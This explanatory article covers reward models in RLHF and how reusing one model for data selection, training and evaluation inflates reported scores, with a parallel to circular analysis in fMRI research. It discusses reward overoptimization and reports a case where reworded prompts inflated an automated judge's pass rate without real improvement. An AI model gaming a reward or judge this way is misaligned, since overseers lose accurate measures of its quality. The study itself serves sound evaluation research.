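# Reusing one learned reward model for data selection, optimization and evaluation

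## What a reward model is and where a training pipeline uses it

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which should be higher the better people would find the response. Developers of large language models train reward models because much of what people want from an assistant, such as tact or the right amount of detail, can't be checked against an answer key. Human raters can judge these qualities, but a training run requires far more judgements than they can give, so the reward model scores responses in their place.

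Reward models are best known from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) breaks RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they optimize the language model by sampling responses, scoring them with the reward model and making high-scoring responses more likely. The trained reward model is also convenient for choosing training data, comparing versions of the language model and measuring how much it has improved. If developers use one reward model for several of these jobs, they may measure the language model's improvement with the same network that guided its training.

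Some training needs no learned reward model. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) uses only prompts whose answers a program can check for correctness, and so avoids a learned model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". Other pipelines use both program checks and a learned reward model. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) starts with program-checked tasks and later adds RLHF to improve instruction following and the general quality of interaction.

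### From comparisons to scores

Raters usually compare two responses to the same prompt, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer. Each comparison yields a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links such choices to scores. If the reward model gives response $y$ the score $\hat r(x,y)$, the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

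$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores mean an even chance of winning the comparison. A 1-point lead means a 73% chance, and a 3-point lead means a 95% chance.

To build the network, developers typically take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the weights to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison they minimize

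$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_c) - \hat r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss is about 0.05 when the model scores the chosen response 3 points above the rejected one and about 3.05 when it scores it 3 points below, so confident mistakes dominate the training signal. Lambert says most developers train on the comparisons only once to avoid overfitting. That may be too cautious, since Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *REWARDBENCH 2*, a benchmark for reward models, that further passes can help.

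Both formulas contain only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes neither the predicted choices nor the loss, and the data cannot determine that constant. Since raters compare responses to the same prompt, one could even add a different constant for each prompt and fit the comparisons equally well. Because a single score has no meaning on its own, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, recommends either imposing a normalization or interpreting a reward model only through the comparisons and rankings it induces.

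A generative reward model is a language model that instead writes out a verdict on one or two responses, sometimes after reasoning. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses this type, citing evidence that it generalizes better than Bradley–Terry models. When the verdict is randomly sampled, the same pair can get a different verdict on a second run.

### Policies and how far they move

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called a policy, a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over the possible responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. Optimizing the policy means shifting probability towards responses with high scores. $\pi_0$ denotes the initial policy.

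Best-of-N does this without changing the model's weights. The developer draws $N$ responses from $\pi_0$, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. This amounts to a new policy, since a high-scoring response that is rare under $\pi_0$ becomes common among the responses kept. Larger $N$ gives a higher expected score but takes more computation, with diminishing returns, as *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes.

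Reinforcement learning changes the weights, and here developers usually add a brake. Besides rewarding high scores, the standard objective charges the policy for moving away from where it began:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, \hat r(x,y) \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)\big)$ over responses drawn from the new policy. It is zero when the two policies agree. If the new policy always gives one response that $\pi_0$ gave once in a hundred tries, the divergence is $\log 100$, or about 4.6. The number $\tau$ sets the strength of the brake, and the ideal solution has a simple form:

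$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\tau}.$$

Raising a response's score by $\tau$ points multiplies its relative probability by about 2.7, whether the extra points reflect better quality or an error in the reward model.

KL divergence also lets us compare best-of-N and reinforcement learning on the same scale. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, cites an upper bound of $\log N - (N-1)/N$ for best-of-N. The bound is 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000, so best-of-N stays fairly close to the starting policy unless the developer draws a great many samples. However, distance from the starting policy is a poor guide to how much damage optimization does. Wahi points out that a policy can move far in directions where the scores are accurate, or move a little and reach a nearby error.

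### Four places to use the score

Consider a developer with a starting policy, a large set of prompts and one reward model.

The first use is to choose training data. The developer samples several responses to each prompt (10 to 30 or more in successful implementations, according to Lambert), scores them, and fine-tunes the policy on the best, which can be either the top response to each prompt or the top responses overall. In Lambert's example, with five prompts and four responses each, the top five overall include two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth. Selection across prompts is somewhat suspect because it depends on the constant added to each prompt's scores, which the comparisons leave undetermined. Developers also use scores to pick pairs of better and worse responses as new preference data, a practice that *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) describes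 as common.

Next, the policy generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses the scores as rewards to update the policy's weights in small steps. The pipeline uses the reward model most heavily here because every update depends on the scores.

Training produces a series of saved versions of the policy, called checkpoints, and the developer has to choose one. An easy rule is to score each checkpoint's responses to a set of held-out prompts with the reward model and keep the checkpoint with the highest average. Choosing among twenty checkpoints is much weaker optimization than thousands of weight updates, but a checkpoint picked for its high score still tends to be worse than that score suggests (the winner's curse).

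Last comes the report: the final policy's average score, or its rate of wins over the starting policy, on some test prompts.

Recent surveys show that reward models serve most of these purposes. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, sort the uses into data selection, policy training and inference, where the model ranks finished outputs. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) divides them almost identically, and Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, cover filtering, iterative fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and best-of-N. These surveys describe reward models in general and do not count the developers who use one particular model for all four purposes.

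Individual recipes show both practices. *Rufus-Air* (2026) trained against an open reward model and tracked a reward-model score on held-out prompts every five steps. Held-out prompts reveal whether the policy has only learned the training prompts, but they cannot expose an error that the reward model makes on both sets of prompts. *BiasReducer* (2026) instead used a separate language model, Claude Sonnet 5, for the final assessment and did not use it for best-of-N selection or training.

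### The optimism gap

Let $r(x,y)$ be the true reward, meaning the quality that the score ought to track, and call the reward model's own score $\hat r(x,y)$ the proxy reward. Averaging each over prompts and over the policy's responses gives $J(\pi)$ for true reward and $\hat J(\pi)$ for proxy reward. The optimism gap is the apparent improvement minus the real one:

$$G(\pi) = \big[\hat J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi_0)\big] - \big[J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)\big].$$

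Suppose training raises the average proxy reward by 1.2 points and the average true reward by 0.6, leaving a gap of 0.6. If every response had improved by the same amount, the proxy would predict that raters prefer the new policy's response 77% of the time, but they would actually prefer it 65% of the time.

Wahi defines the same quantity in two steps, first the difference between proxy and true reward for a single policy, then the change in that difference from the starting policy. Subtracting the starting policy's difference removes errors that were already present at the start. If the reward model overrates every response by exactly 2 points, the optimism gap is zero even though every score is wrong. The subtraction also cancels the undetermined constants, provided both policies answer the same prompts.

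Subtracting proxy reward from true reward requires a common scale, and two evaluators rarely share one. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) rates policies with Elo, a system from chess that turns wins and losses in paired comparisons into points. The paper fits separate ratings for each evaluator and cautions that the resulting axes do not share a numerical scale. Win rates against the same opponent on the same prompts are easier to compare.

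True reward is also an idealization, since nobody can observe it directly. Experimenters often replace it with a gold reward model, a separate and usually larger model whose outputs they treat as the truth. The gold model of Raychev and colleagues had 32 billion parameters and matched the ordering by Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories. A gap relative to such a model measures disagreement between two learned models. How well it measures disagreement with people depends on the gold model.

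### Three questions about reuse

Reusing a reward model raises three questions that are easy to run together.

A positive optimism gap means that the reported score is too high, which is a measurement problem. The score can be far too high even when nothing has got worse. Wahi describes a production case in which a revised prompt raised the pass rate from an automated judge of explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the system's precision in identifying defects, its actual task, did not change.

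*Is the policy worse than it would have been?* Here the comparison is with the policy the developer would have obtained from the same budget without reusing the reward model. Using the model to choose data, supply rewards or pick checkpoints can change the answer, because each use affects which policy the developer ends up with. Using it only for reporting cannot, unless somebody acts on the report. Answering one of the first two questions therefore doesn't settle the other. For example, a developer who selects data and optimizes with one reward model, then has human raters do the final evaluation, may report an accurate score for a policy that is weaker than it needed to be.

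Errors in the reward model do not always harm training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts reward errors by their effect on training and finds that responses with mediocre proxy reward can hold optimization back. Accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons also does not reliably predict how well a reward model will train a policy. In creative-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model more often than judges that answered immediately, but the judges that answered immediately trained policies with a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. The experimenters also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so the result does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

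Many decisions, such as which checkpoint to keep or which training method to adopt, require only a correct ranking of the policies. Inflated scores don't change the ranking if every candidate's score is inflated by the same amount. Suppose policy A has a true gain of 0.6 and a proxy gain of 1.2, a gap of 0.6, and policy B has a true gain of 0.4. If B's gap is also 0.6, its proxy gain is 1.0 and A correctly ranks first. If B's gap is 0.9, its proxy gain is 1.3 and B ranks first even though it is worse. The ranking therefore depends on how much the gap varies between policies, and the gap is most likely to vary when some candidates have been optimized against the reward model more than others.

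Even a fixed evaluator can rank two policies differently at different points in training. Raychev and colleagues trained one policy against a reasoning judge they had fine-tuned for the task and another against the off-the-shelf version. The first policy peaked higher, at 803 Elo points on the gold model's scale, but had dropped to 501 by step 460, when the second was at 542.

### Three degrees of reuse

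In the simplest case, "the same reward model" means that one set of weights scores the training data or supplies the reward, and later scores the trained model's outputs. Any errors in those weights are then present in both training and evaluation.

If a developer trains a second reward model on the same preference data, both models will share the data's sampling errors. For example, if the raters happened to see several long answers that were also unusually good, both models may overrate length. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) covers a related problem, in which analysts use a predictive model to estimate how well a rule for assigning treatments would work. For an unbiased estimate, the rule must be statistically independent of both the predictive model and the historical dataset, so a new model alone is not enough. Data can also be reused less obviously.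 *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) draws its RLHF training set from the same three sources that *Nemotron 3 Nano* lists as training data for its generative reward model. Sharing prompts creates a weaker dependence than sharing the raters' verdicts, but the policy still trains on prompts for which the reward model has already seen answers.

The loosest degree of reuse involves a related model, which has its own weights and comparisons but shares an origin with the first. Two reward models may start from the same pretrained network, or learn from labels that the same language model wrote. Malik and colleagues found that RLHF can work markedly worse unless the reward model comes from the same lineage as the policy. This gives developers a reason to train with a reward model related to the policy, which narrows their options and makes it more likely that an evaluator chosen on the same grounds will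 be related to the training reward model. Evaluators are often related to each other too. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) used a newly trained reward model to pick the best of eight responses and two other reward models to judge the picks. The new model was built on Gemma 2, so the judges came from a different family, but both judges were built on Llama 3.1, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated models would be.

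## Why the highest-scoring outputs are overrated

Even a reward model whose errors (score minus true reward) average zero will, on average, overrate the responses it scores highest. Suppose a developer draws two equally good responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the higher score. The reward model overrates or underrates each response by 1 point, independently and with equal probability. The kept response has an error of −1 only if both responses do, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise, its error is +1. Its average error is therefore $\tfrac34(1) + \tfrac14(-1) = 0.5$.

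Responses usually differ in quality as well, so a high score can come from a good response, a favourable error or some of each. Choosing the highest score favours both. If the reward model gives each response a fixed score, we can write the effect exactly. Let $w(y) = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the factor by which selection or training changes the probability of response $y$. Since $w$ averages 1 under the starting policy,

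$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(w, e).$$

The left side, averaged over prompts, is the optimism gap. It depends on whether the responses that became more common are the overrated ones, and not on the average error. Best-of-16 makes a response at the top of the score distribution 16 times as common and a median response about 2,000 times rarer. Overrated responses are more likely to be near the top, so the covariance is usually positive.

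### The optimizer's curse

*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) traces this effect to 1971 work on auctions and 1984 work on managers' decisions, where it was called postdecision surprise. In 2006, the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called it the optimizer's curse. They considered someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. They assumed that the estimates are conditionally unbiased, meaning that whatever the true values are, each option's estimate equals its true value on average. The estimate for the chosen option is still too high on average.

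Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a two-step proof. Let $i$ be the option with the highest score and $b$ the option with the highest true reward. Then

$$\hat r_i - r_i \;\ge\; \hat r_i - r_b \;\ge\; \hat r_b - r_b.$$

The first inequality holds because no option has a higher true reward than $b$, and the second because no option has a higher score than $i$. The right-hand side averages zero by assumption, so the left-hand side, which is the overstatement of the chosen option, averages at least zero. It averages more than zero if errors sometimes give a worse option the highest score. The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent or normally distributed. A reward model's scores contain an arbitrary constant for each prompt, so the assumption only has to hold after subtracting that constant.

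When options are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate overstates its option's true value by an average of 0.56 for two options, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. The overstatement shrinks when the options' true values differ, though more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. For three options whose true values are 1 point apart, Smith and Winkler (2007) revised the average overstatement from 0.22 to 0.54 in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. It is this large even though the best option gets the highest estimate 73% of the time.

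*The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) points out that when we pick the option with the highest estimate, a naive estimate of the result is too optimistic, but this doesn't make the choice a mistake.

### Best-of-N with normal errors

If true reward and error are independent and normally distributed, we can calculate how much of the winner's score is true reward. For a single prompt, we set the starting policy's average true reward to zero. True reward has standard deviation $\sigma_r$, and error has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_e$.

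The scores are then normal with standard deviation $\sigma_s = \sqrt{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_e^2}$. The highest of $N$ scores averages $m_N \sigma_s$, where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution (1.03 for 4 draws and 1.77 for 16). It remains to split this score into true reward and error. Among all responses with score $s$, the average true reward is $\lambda s$, where

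$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true reward. Best-of-N looks only at scores, so this average also holds for the winner:

$$\text{score} = m_N\sigma_s, \qquad \text{true reward} = \lambda\, m_N\sigma_s, \qquad \text{overstatement} = (1-\lambda)\, m_N\sigma_s.$$

If true reward and error both have a standard deviation of 1, then $\sigma_s = 1.41$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. The best of 16 responses scores about 2.50 on average, of which 1.25 is true reward and 1.25 is error. The best of 4 scores about 1.46, of which 0.73 is true reward. Drawing more responses therefore increases the winner's true reward and the error in its score at the same rate.

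Both grow slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the standard result that $m_N$ approaches $\sqrt{2\log N}$ from below. With 1,000 responses, the winner scores about 4.58, but its true reward is about 2.29. The approximation is poor for small $N$. For four candidates it gives 1.67, when the correct value is 1.03, as Hu and Tang (2026) note in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*.

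Reinforcement learning splits the gain in the same way under these assumptions. The ideal KL-penalized policy multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{\hat r/\tau}$, which raises average true reward by $\sigma_r^2/\tau$ and average error by $\sigma_e^2/\tau$. If $\tau = 0.8$ and both standard deviations are 1, the average score rises by 2.5 and true reward by 1.25, as in best-of-16. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the general rule that optimization increases true reward and noise in proportion to their variances.

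### How the gap depends on accuracy

Developers rarely know $\lambda$, but they often measure how frequently a reward model picks the better of two responses. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, relate this accuracy to $\lambda$ in the normal model. Their integral simplifies to

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac1\pi \arcsin\sqrt{\lambda}.$$

Equal standard deviations give an accuracy of 75%. The table keeps the standard deviation of true reward at 1 and varies the error.

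| Pairwise accuracy | SD of error | Best of 4: score | Best of 4: true reward | Best of 16: score | Best of 16: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.08 | 3.33 | 0.32 | 5.71 | 0.55 |
| 70% | 1.38 | 1.75 | 0.61 | 3.00 | 1.04 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 80% | 0.73 | 1.27 | 0.83 | 2.18 | 1.43 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 1.08 | 0.98 | 1.86 | 1.68 |

The least accurate reward model gives its winner the highest score, but that winner has the lowest true reward. With best-of-16, raising accuracy from 75% to 90% reduces how much the score overstates the winner's true reward from 1.25 to 0.18, and increases the true reward by about a third.

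Accuracy here means agreement with the true order of two random responses from the same policy. A benchmark figure measures something else if human labels are inconsistent or if the benchmark pairs come from several models. Wen and colleagues made ten reward models by flipping different fractions of the training labels, then used each in turn as the true reward for the others. More accurate reward models generally led to better policies, but optimizing against reward models of similar accuracy could give quite different results. As $N$ grew, true reward barely fell in some cases and dropped noticeably in others.

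### Where the normal model fails

If errors are normal and independent of quality, a higher score always means higher expected true reward, so overoptimization in the strict sense, where true reward falls, can't happen. But when Gao and colleagues trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on labels from a larger gold model, the gold reward rose at first and then fell as they optimized harder. They concluded that either the noise has a different distribution or there is some other kind of error.

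Extreme errors may be more common than a normal distribution predicts. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out how best-of-N behaves as $N$ grows without limit and true reward is bounded. With independent normal errors, true reward approaches its maximum. With Laplace errors, which have somewhat heavier tails, it levels off below the maximum. With still heavier tails, such as those of Student's t distribution, it eventually returns to the starting policy's average. An extremely high score is then far more likely to come from an extreme error than from a very good response, so it carries almost no information about quality.

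Overrating is worse if the reward model is most erratic on bad responses. With enough samples, the highest-scoring response will usually be a bad one whose score is far too high, and it can be worse than a randomly chosen response even if the errors are normally distributed. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, one reward model that failed in this way still ranked pairs correctly 83% of the time. Such failures seem less common in practice. They were rare across 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses per prompt, and all occurred in code generation.

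Errors can also correlate with true reward. If both are normal with covariance $c$, each extra point of score brings

$$\frac{\sigma_r^2 + c}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_e^2 + 2c}$$

points of true reward on average. This is negative when $c < -\sigma_r^2$, which happens if the reward model penalizes quality by more than it rewards it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that optimizing the score still improves true reward whenever true reward varies more than the error, because the covariance then can't be negative enough to reverse the sign.

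### Shrinking the winner's score

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior, a distribution describing how the true values vary before anyone scores them. The decision-maker then ranks options by their posterior means, the average true value given the prior and the estimate. In the normal model with average true reward $\mu$, the posterior mean is

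$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid \hat r] = \mu + \lambda(\hat r - \mu).$$

This is called shrinkage because it moves every score towards the average. In the example, a winning score of 2.50 shrinks to 1.25, the response's expected true reward. The shrunken value is right on average for responses with any given score, so it is also right on average for the winner. In terms of the earlier covariance, the remaining error no longer depends on the score, so choosing by score can't favour overestimated responses.

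The same property holds under much heavier optimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the posterior mean as the proxy reward in a proof about how much a policy can gain from a given number of comparisons. Expected proxy reward then equals expected true reward for any policy that relies on the same comparisons.

Hu and Tang tested shrinkage on language models that rewrote their own instructions, with four candidate rewrites at a time. When they scored candidates on 16 tasks, the winners' measured advantage over the other candidates was 5.0 percentage points too high on average. After shrinkage, the average advantage was within 0.6 points of the result on held-out tasks. But estimates of $\lambda$ from a single run were imprecise.

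As Ben-Haim notes, the distributions are hard to get. A developer who believes that $\lambda$ is 0.8 when it is 0.5 will shrink 2.50 only to 2.00 and still overstate the winner by 0.75. Training a reward model does some shrinkage automatically, because the loss penalizes confident scores that turn out wrong, but only for responses like those in the training data, not for the unusual ones that optimization finds. Gao and colleagues rescaled their reward models' scores to best fit validation data, and the scores still diverged from gold reward.

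Shrinkage also doesn't improve the top-scoring response. If $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are the same for every response, the ranking doesn't change, so the developer picks the same response as before, but with a less inflated estimate of its quality.

### Three kinds of error

So far $e$ has been a single quantity. For a reward model it has three parts with different causes:

$$e = \underbrace{b(x,y)}_{\text{systematic error}} + \underbrace{u(x,y)}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\text{scoring noise}}.$$

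Scoring noise $\varepsilon$ is the part of a score that changes each time a model scores the same response. It arises when a language model judge samples its verdict. A Bradley–Terry reward model normally has none, because it gives the same input the same score every time.

Estimation error $u$ comes from the particular comparisons in the training set, so it would change with a new sample. Systematic error $b$ is the average error that would remain if the developer retrained the reward model many times on fresh comparisons of the same kind. For example, raters may consistently prefer a confident tone to a correct answer, or the network may be unable to detect a subtle mistake.

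Scoring noise, estimation error and systematic error all inflate the winner's score. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, derives the same overstatement as above and stresses that its size depends on the variance of the whole error, not only of the noise. Suppose the error variance of 1 in the example consists of 0.5 from scoring noise and 0.25 from each of the other two. If the three are independent and normal, each contributes to the winner's score in proportion to its variance. The best of 16 still scores 2.50, of which 1.25 comes from true reward, 0.62 from scoring noise, 0.31 from estimation error and 0.31 from systematic error.

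If the same judge scores the winner again, the new scoring noise averages zero because it did not affect which response won, so the second score averages about 1.87. Shah and Li (2026) prove in *Holdout Best-of-N* that one fresh score is enough for an unbiased estimate of the judge's average score for the winner, provided the scores are independent. In the example, that average is still 0.62 above the true reward because rescoring does not change the judge's estimation and systematic errors. For a deterministic reward model, these two kinds of error make up the whole error of 1.25, and every repeat score is 2.50.

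Repeated scoring helps more before selection than after. If the judge scores each of the 16 responses ten times and the developer picks the one with the highest average, the winner's true reward rises from 1.25 to 1.42 and the overstatement falls to 0.78. However, more repetitions can't reduce the overstatement below 0.72, because averaging doesn't remove the judge's fixed errors.

More preference data reduces estimation error, but the benefits can come slowly. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model, then tried best-of-N with up to 8,192 responses. The highest gold reward they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 as the number of comparisons increases 500-fold.

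Systematic error can produce a large overstatement even without noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* gives an example where a model of the wrong shape predicts the effect of a treatment that ranges from 0 to 1. The best treatment, say 0.8, would yield an outcome of $y_{\max}$. The model recommends 1 and predicts 90% of $y_{\max}$, but the actual outcome is zero. The model is accurate on the historical data, and splitting the sample doesn't help because the model makes the same mistake on both halves.

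A developer can measure scoring noise by scoring the same response repeatedly. Estimation error and systematic error are harder to separate because both are fixed in any single reward model. Retraining on fresh comparisons shows how much the scores vary with the training sample, but finding the systematic error requires an independent measure of true reward, such as careful human judgements.

### When selection does not inflate, and when inflation does not matter

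The covariance formula also implies that selection does not inflate a reported score if the selection is independent of the error in that score. This is true when outputs are chosen at random, or by another evaluator whose errors are unrelated to those in the reported score, which is the reason for using separate reward models.

An error that all candidates share also doesn't affect which one is chosen. Smith and Winkler illustrate this by changing the example of two equally good options so that the two errors are either both high or both low. The winner's error is then +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so it averages zero. But a bonus for length isn't a shared error when responses differ in length.

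Inflated scores may also leave a decision unchanged. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies experiments with several treatments, notes that the loss from choosing the wrong option depends on which option one chooses, not on its estimated value. Best-of-N likewise picks the same winner after any change to the scores that preserves their order.

Scores rank policies correctly when they are equally inflated, but they can also do so when the inflation differs. In the main example, best-of-16 has a larger optimism gap than best-of-4, 1.25 against 0.73, yet the scores rank them correctly because half of each policy's gain in score is a gain in true reward. The ranking can be wrong when that share differs. Suppose the reward model's error has a standard deviation of 1 on essays but only 0.5 on summaries, while true reward varies equally in both. An essay that scores 2.5 has an expected true reward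 of 1.25, and a summary that scores 2.0 has one of 1.6, so a developer who picks training examples by raw score would prefer the essay even though the summary is likely to be better.

The same thing can happen when the reward model was used to improve only one of two policies. Better training data, chosen without the reward model, might raise one policy's true reward by 1.5. If the reward model's errors are unrelated to that change, the policy's score also rises by about 1.5. Best-of-16 would appear much better because its score rises by 2.50, although its true gain is only 1.25.

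## Circular analysis in neuroscience and how far the parallel holds

In 2009, two groups of researchers argued that many brain-imaging studies had overstated their results by using the same data twice, first to decide which parts of the brain to analyse and then to measure the effect there. This is the winner's curse on a large scale, because researchers can choose from tens of thousands of locations in a brain scan. The dispute that followed helped clarify when using data twice does no harm.

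Most of the studies used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. The scanner records a signal from each of many small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. Researchers look for voxels with a high contrast, which is the difference in response between two conditions, such as seeing faces and houses. They often group these voxels into a region of interest and analyse it in more detail.

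Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, define double dipping as using the same data to select what to analyse and to analyse it. They accept this if the result is statistically independent of the selection criterion under the null hypothesis that the effect doesn't exist. Otherwise, the noise that helps a voxel get selected also affects the result.

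### Effects found in noise

Their first demonstration used scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The analysis tested whether activity in the inferior temporal cortex reveals which judgement a person is making and what kind of object they are seeing. The researchers used all the scanning runs to select voxels that responded differently to any two conditions. They then split the data, training a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and testing it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified both the judgement and the object category with more than 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

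The analysis did about as well on random numbers. With so many voxels to choose from, some had noise that happened to follow the same pattern in the odd and even runs, and the selection step picked those. When the researchers selected voxels without using the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the judgement also fell to chance, while accuracy for the object category fell to about 75% but remained significant. The original analysis had made the two findings look equally strong, even though the one for the judgement came entirely from selection.

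Selection also distorts results in regions that really are active. In a simulation of 18,000 voxels, Kriegeskorte and colleagues made 100 voxels respond equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C or D. They located the region by its A−D contrast, correcting for the number of voxels tested, and then used the same data to test whether it responded more to A than to B. The true difference was zero, so a valid test at the 5% level should be significant in about 5 of 100 simulations. It was significant in 20, and in 9 at the 1% level. The selected region was in the right place, but a voxel at its edge was more likely to be selected if noise had raised its response to A.

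The researchers also checked all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one non-independent analysis in 57 of them (42%), and another 20 had too little information to tell. They didn't conclude that the main claims of these papers were wrong, since a claim might not depend on the distorted analysis, or the distortion might be small.

Under their proposed policy, researchers first ask whether they need to select at all, because they can often test every voxel and correct for the number of tests. If they do need to select, they should show that the result is independent of the selection criterion, and can then use all the data for both selection and analysis. If they can't show this, they should select on one part of the data and analyse another. As a last resort, they can publish the biased result with a visible warning in the figure. The burden of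 proof is on the researcher, so being unable to think of a way that selection could bias the result is not enough to show independence.

### Brain activity and personality

*Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) examined reported correlations between brain activity and people's traits. Some were as high as 0.96, which seemed implausible for such noisy measurements. Even if two quantities are perfectly correlated, the expected correlation between imperfect measurements of them is the square root of the product of the measurements' reliabilities (how well each correlates with a repeat of itself). Vul and colleagues assumed reliabilities of 0.8 for personality scales and 0.7 for fMRI, which puts the highest expected correlation just under 0.75.

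Vul and colleagues found 55 articles with correlations of this kind and asked the researchers how they had calculated them. Of the 53 articles for which they got answers, 28 had used a non-independent analysis. Typically, the researchers correlated each voxel's activity with the trait across participants, kept the voxels whose correlation passed a threshold, and reported the correlation for those voxels from the same data. Vul and colleagues applied this procedure to 1,000 simulated experiments that contained only noise, each with 10 participants and 10,000 voxels, and it produced very high correlations and convincing scatter plots. They also compared temperatures on an Alaskan island with the daily changes of 3,315 stocks over ten trading days. The stocks that matched best had an average correlation of −0.87 with the temperature, but this would not help an investor predict their later changes.

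Some of the criticized researchers replied. In *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009) defended the whole-brain analysis as a valid single step for finding regions where a correlation exists. They argued that the correlation reported afterwards only describes what the test has already found. In their *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, Nichols and Poline (2009) also defended existing practice, pointing to established methods for controlling false alarms across the brain.

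In *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies"* (2009), the original critics noted that nobody had denied the correlations were inflated. They agreed that a properly corrected whole-brain test can show that a correlation isn't zero, but they had found published corrections that were far too weak. One threshold let through at least one cluster of voxels in almost every simulation of pure noise. They also showed that researchers had treated the size of the correlations as a finding. One 2005 paper concluded from a non-independent correlation that brain activity explained 74% of the variation in how accurately people sense their own bodies, compared with 16% for a personality questionnaire.

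The exchange did not settle how large the inflation was. Vul and colleagues knew of only one reanalysis, in which a correlation fell from about 0.81 to 0.56, reducing the share of variation explained from 66% to 31%. Another commentator, Tal Yarkoni, blamed small samples rather than non-independence. The two work together, since a small sample makes every voxel's correlation noisier and selection then tends to pick voxels whose correlations are inflated by noise.

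The problem was known by 1950. Vul and colleagues cite an experiment from that year in which the psychologist Edward Cureton chose test questions by how well they predicted a random outcome, then used the same data to measure how well the test worked. The result, which he called "Baloney!", was that the test appeared to work very well.

### The independence condition

Let $S$ be the event that the criterion selects a particular region, and let $T$ be the result calculated there. The condition is that, under the null hypothesis,

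$$P(T \le t \mid S) = P(T \le t) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

The result must be statistically independent of whether the criterion selected the region. The region-of-interest simulation violates this requirement because the selection contrast A−D and the test contrast A−B both contain the noise in A. If the noise is independent across conditions and has equal variance in each, the two contrasts have a correlation of 0.5.

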